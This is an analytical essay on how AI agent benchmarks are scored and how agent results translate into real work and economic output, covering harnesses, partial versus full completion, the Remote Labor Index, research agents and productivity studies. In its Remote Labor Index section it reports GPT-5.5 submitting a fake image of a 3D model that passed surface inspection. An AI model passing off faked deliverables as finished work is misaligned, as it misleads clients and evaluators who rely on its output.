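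Such a gap may mean that the generic harness hides what the model can do, which is how OpenAI interprets Sol's low score on the games. It says it trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning in the history, so a harness that discards it removes something they rely on. But a harness is also part of an agent's surroundings, and a model that loses much of its skill when the form of its memory changes has failed to carry that skill to unfamiliar conditions. A person would probably adapt to playing from brief notes, despite finding it annoying.

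Whether an agent's skill comes from the model or the harness hardly matters to a customer who buys both together, but it matters a lot to the claim that training produces general agents. If the skill depends on the harness, engineers would have to supply the right one for each kind of work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) puts a set of grid mazes, ARC-AGI-3 and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 behind a common interface, which lets researchers compare harnesses across very different work. It treats any change to a task's description, images or available actions as a new environment, even when the underlying task is the same. By that standard, two published scores on the same benchmark may come from different environments.

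#### Partial and full completion

Scores can also differ because people count success differently. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A partial-completion score gives credit for each part of a task the agent gets right, while a full-completion score counts only tasks where the agent gets every part right.

An agent that scores 90% for partial completion could have almost any full-completion score up to 90%. Suppose every task has ten parts. If the agent gets nine parts right on every task, its full score is 0%. If it does 90% of the tasks perfectly and gets nothing right on the rest, its full score is 90%. If it gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its full score is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Converting one score into the other therefore requires the results for each task, and a chart that shows one company's partial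 score beside another's full score doesn't compare like with like.

Measuring partial completion helps developers see progress, but an agent that completes nine-tenths of the bookings for a trip to Paris may still leave the traveller with a hotel booked for the wrong night.

### Tests on real work

The gap between partial and full success is wide in real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on jobs that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The jobs require an agent to gather its own background information and use several tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% on the institute's marking scheme.

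Work that meets two-thirds of its requirements usually isn't finished. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The two newer models led Epoch's index of general capability at the time. The tasks and the standard came from one small organisation, so other employers might be easier or harder to satisfy.

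#### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis, and reports a total of over 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. The index gives no partial credit.

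The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Decoder reports July 2026 rates of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate had risen more than sixfold, but the best agent still failed on about five projects out of six.

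The models account for only part of the improvement. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, explains that the July agents had a new harness in which a second agent acted as a demanding client. This second agent opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the brief and sent it back for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $50 per project for most models and up to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

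Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI. The AI evaluators ranked the models roughly correctly, but they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a three-dimensional model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model itself. Developers who use AI evaluators to train agents on design work would therefore reward a good deal of bad work.

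METR's time horizons rely on AI doing worse on tasks that take people longer. According to 新智元, that pattern doesn't hold on this index. If so, a horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to how long a design project an agent can finish.

An agent could also score highly on the index without being tested on much of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and adapt when the client changes their mind halfway through.

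#### Research

Agents now do well at reproducing published research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tests whether they can also do new research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up or recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

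Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else attempts their question. Still, engineering was the part with quick, clear feedback, because a program either runs or fails. Deciding whether an experiment answers the question has no such check, and agents have also had the least training in that sort of work.

OpenAI has more data, all from its own staff's use of agents. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The agents completed an estimated 35% of such tasks in October. If people had to intervene in more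 than half of those too, the agents finished fewer than 18% of the tasks alone.

An intervention could be anything from a one-line answer to a rescue. New employees also need help, and their managers don't count the work as a failure. But an agent that needs help at an unpredictable moment in an eight-hour task can't be left to run overnight, so the average success rate overstates how much work a company can hand over.

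### What reaches the economy

Economists can ask more broadly whether people who use AI end up producing more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a software study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

It is tempting to blame unreliable agents for the difference, but reliable ones could produce the same figures. Writing code is only part of making a release. People also decide what to build, test it, review it and approve it. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the work on a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

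1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

If coding was 36% of the work, this comes to 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in the study. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is approximate, because 180% is the top of a range and coding activity isn't the same as coding speed, but a large gain in one stage can easily become a small gain overall.

Downloads depend on demand for new software, which is limited. A perfect agent that helped produce yet another calendar app would do little to increase that demand.

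Companies report a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That question can miss a lot. A company that reported some effect last year gives the same answer this year even if the effect has doubled. New users of agents have to pay for software, training and reorganisation before they save anything, and a company that saves money may have to pass the savings on to its customers through lower prices. Some of the benefit never appears in company accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it.

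Benchmarks may also have raised expectations too high. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks, so scores can rise much faster than usefulness at work.

Unreliable agents probably still account for part of the gap. In the calculation above, review takes as long after a company adopts AI as before, but reviewers need more time to check code from an agent they can't trust. Economists could estimate this effect by timing each stage of the work before and after a company adopts agents. Unreliable agents would add hours to testing and review but wouldn't change how long a slow committee takes to approve the work.
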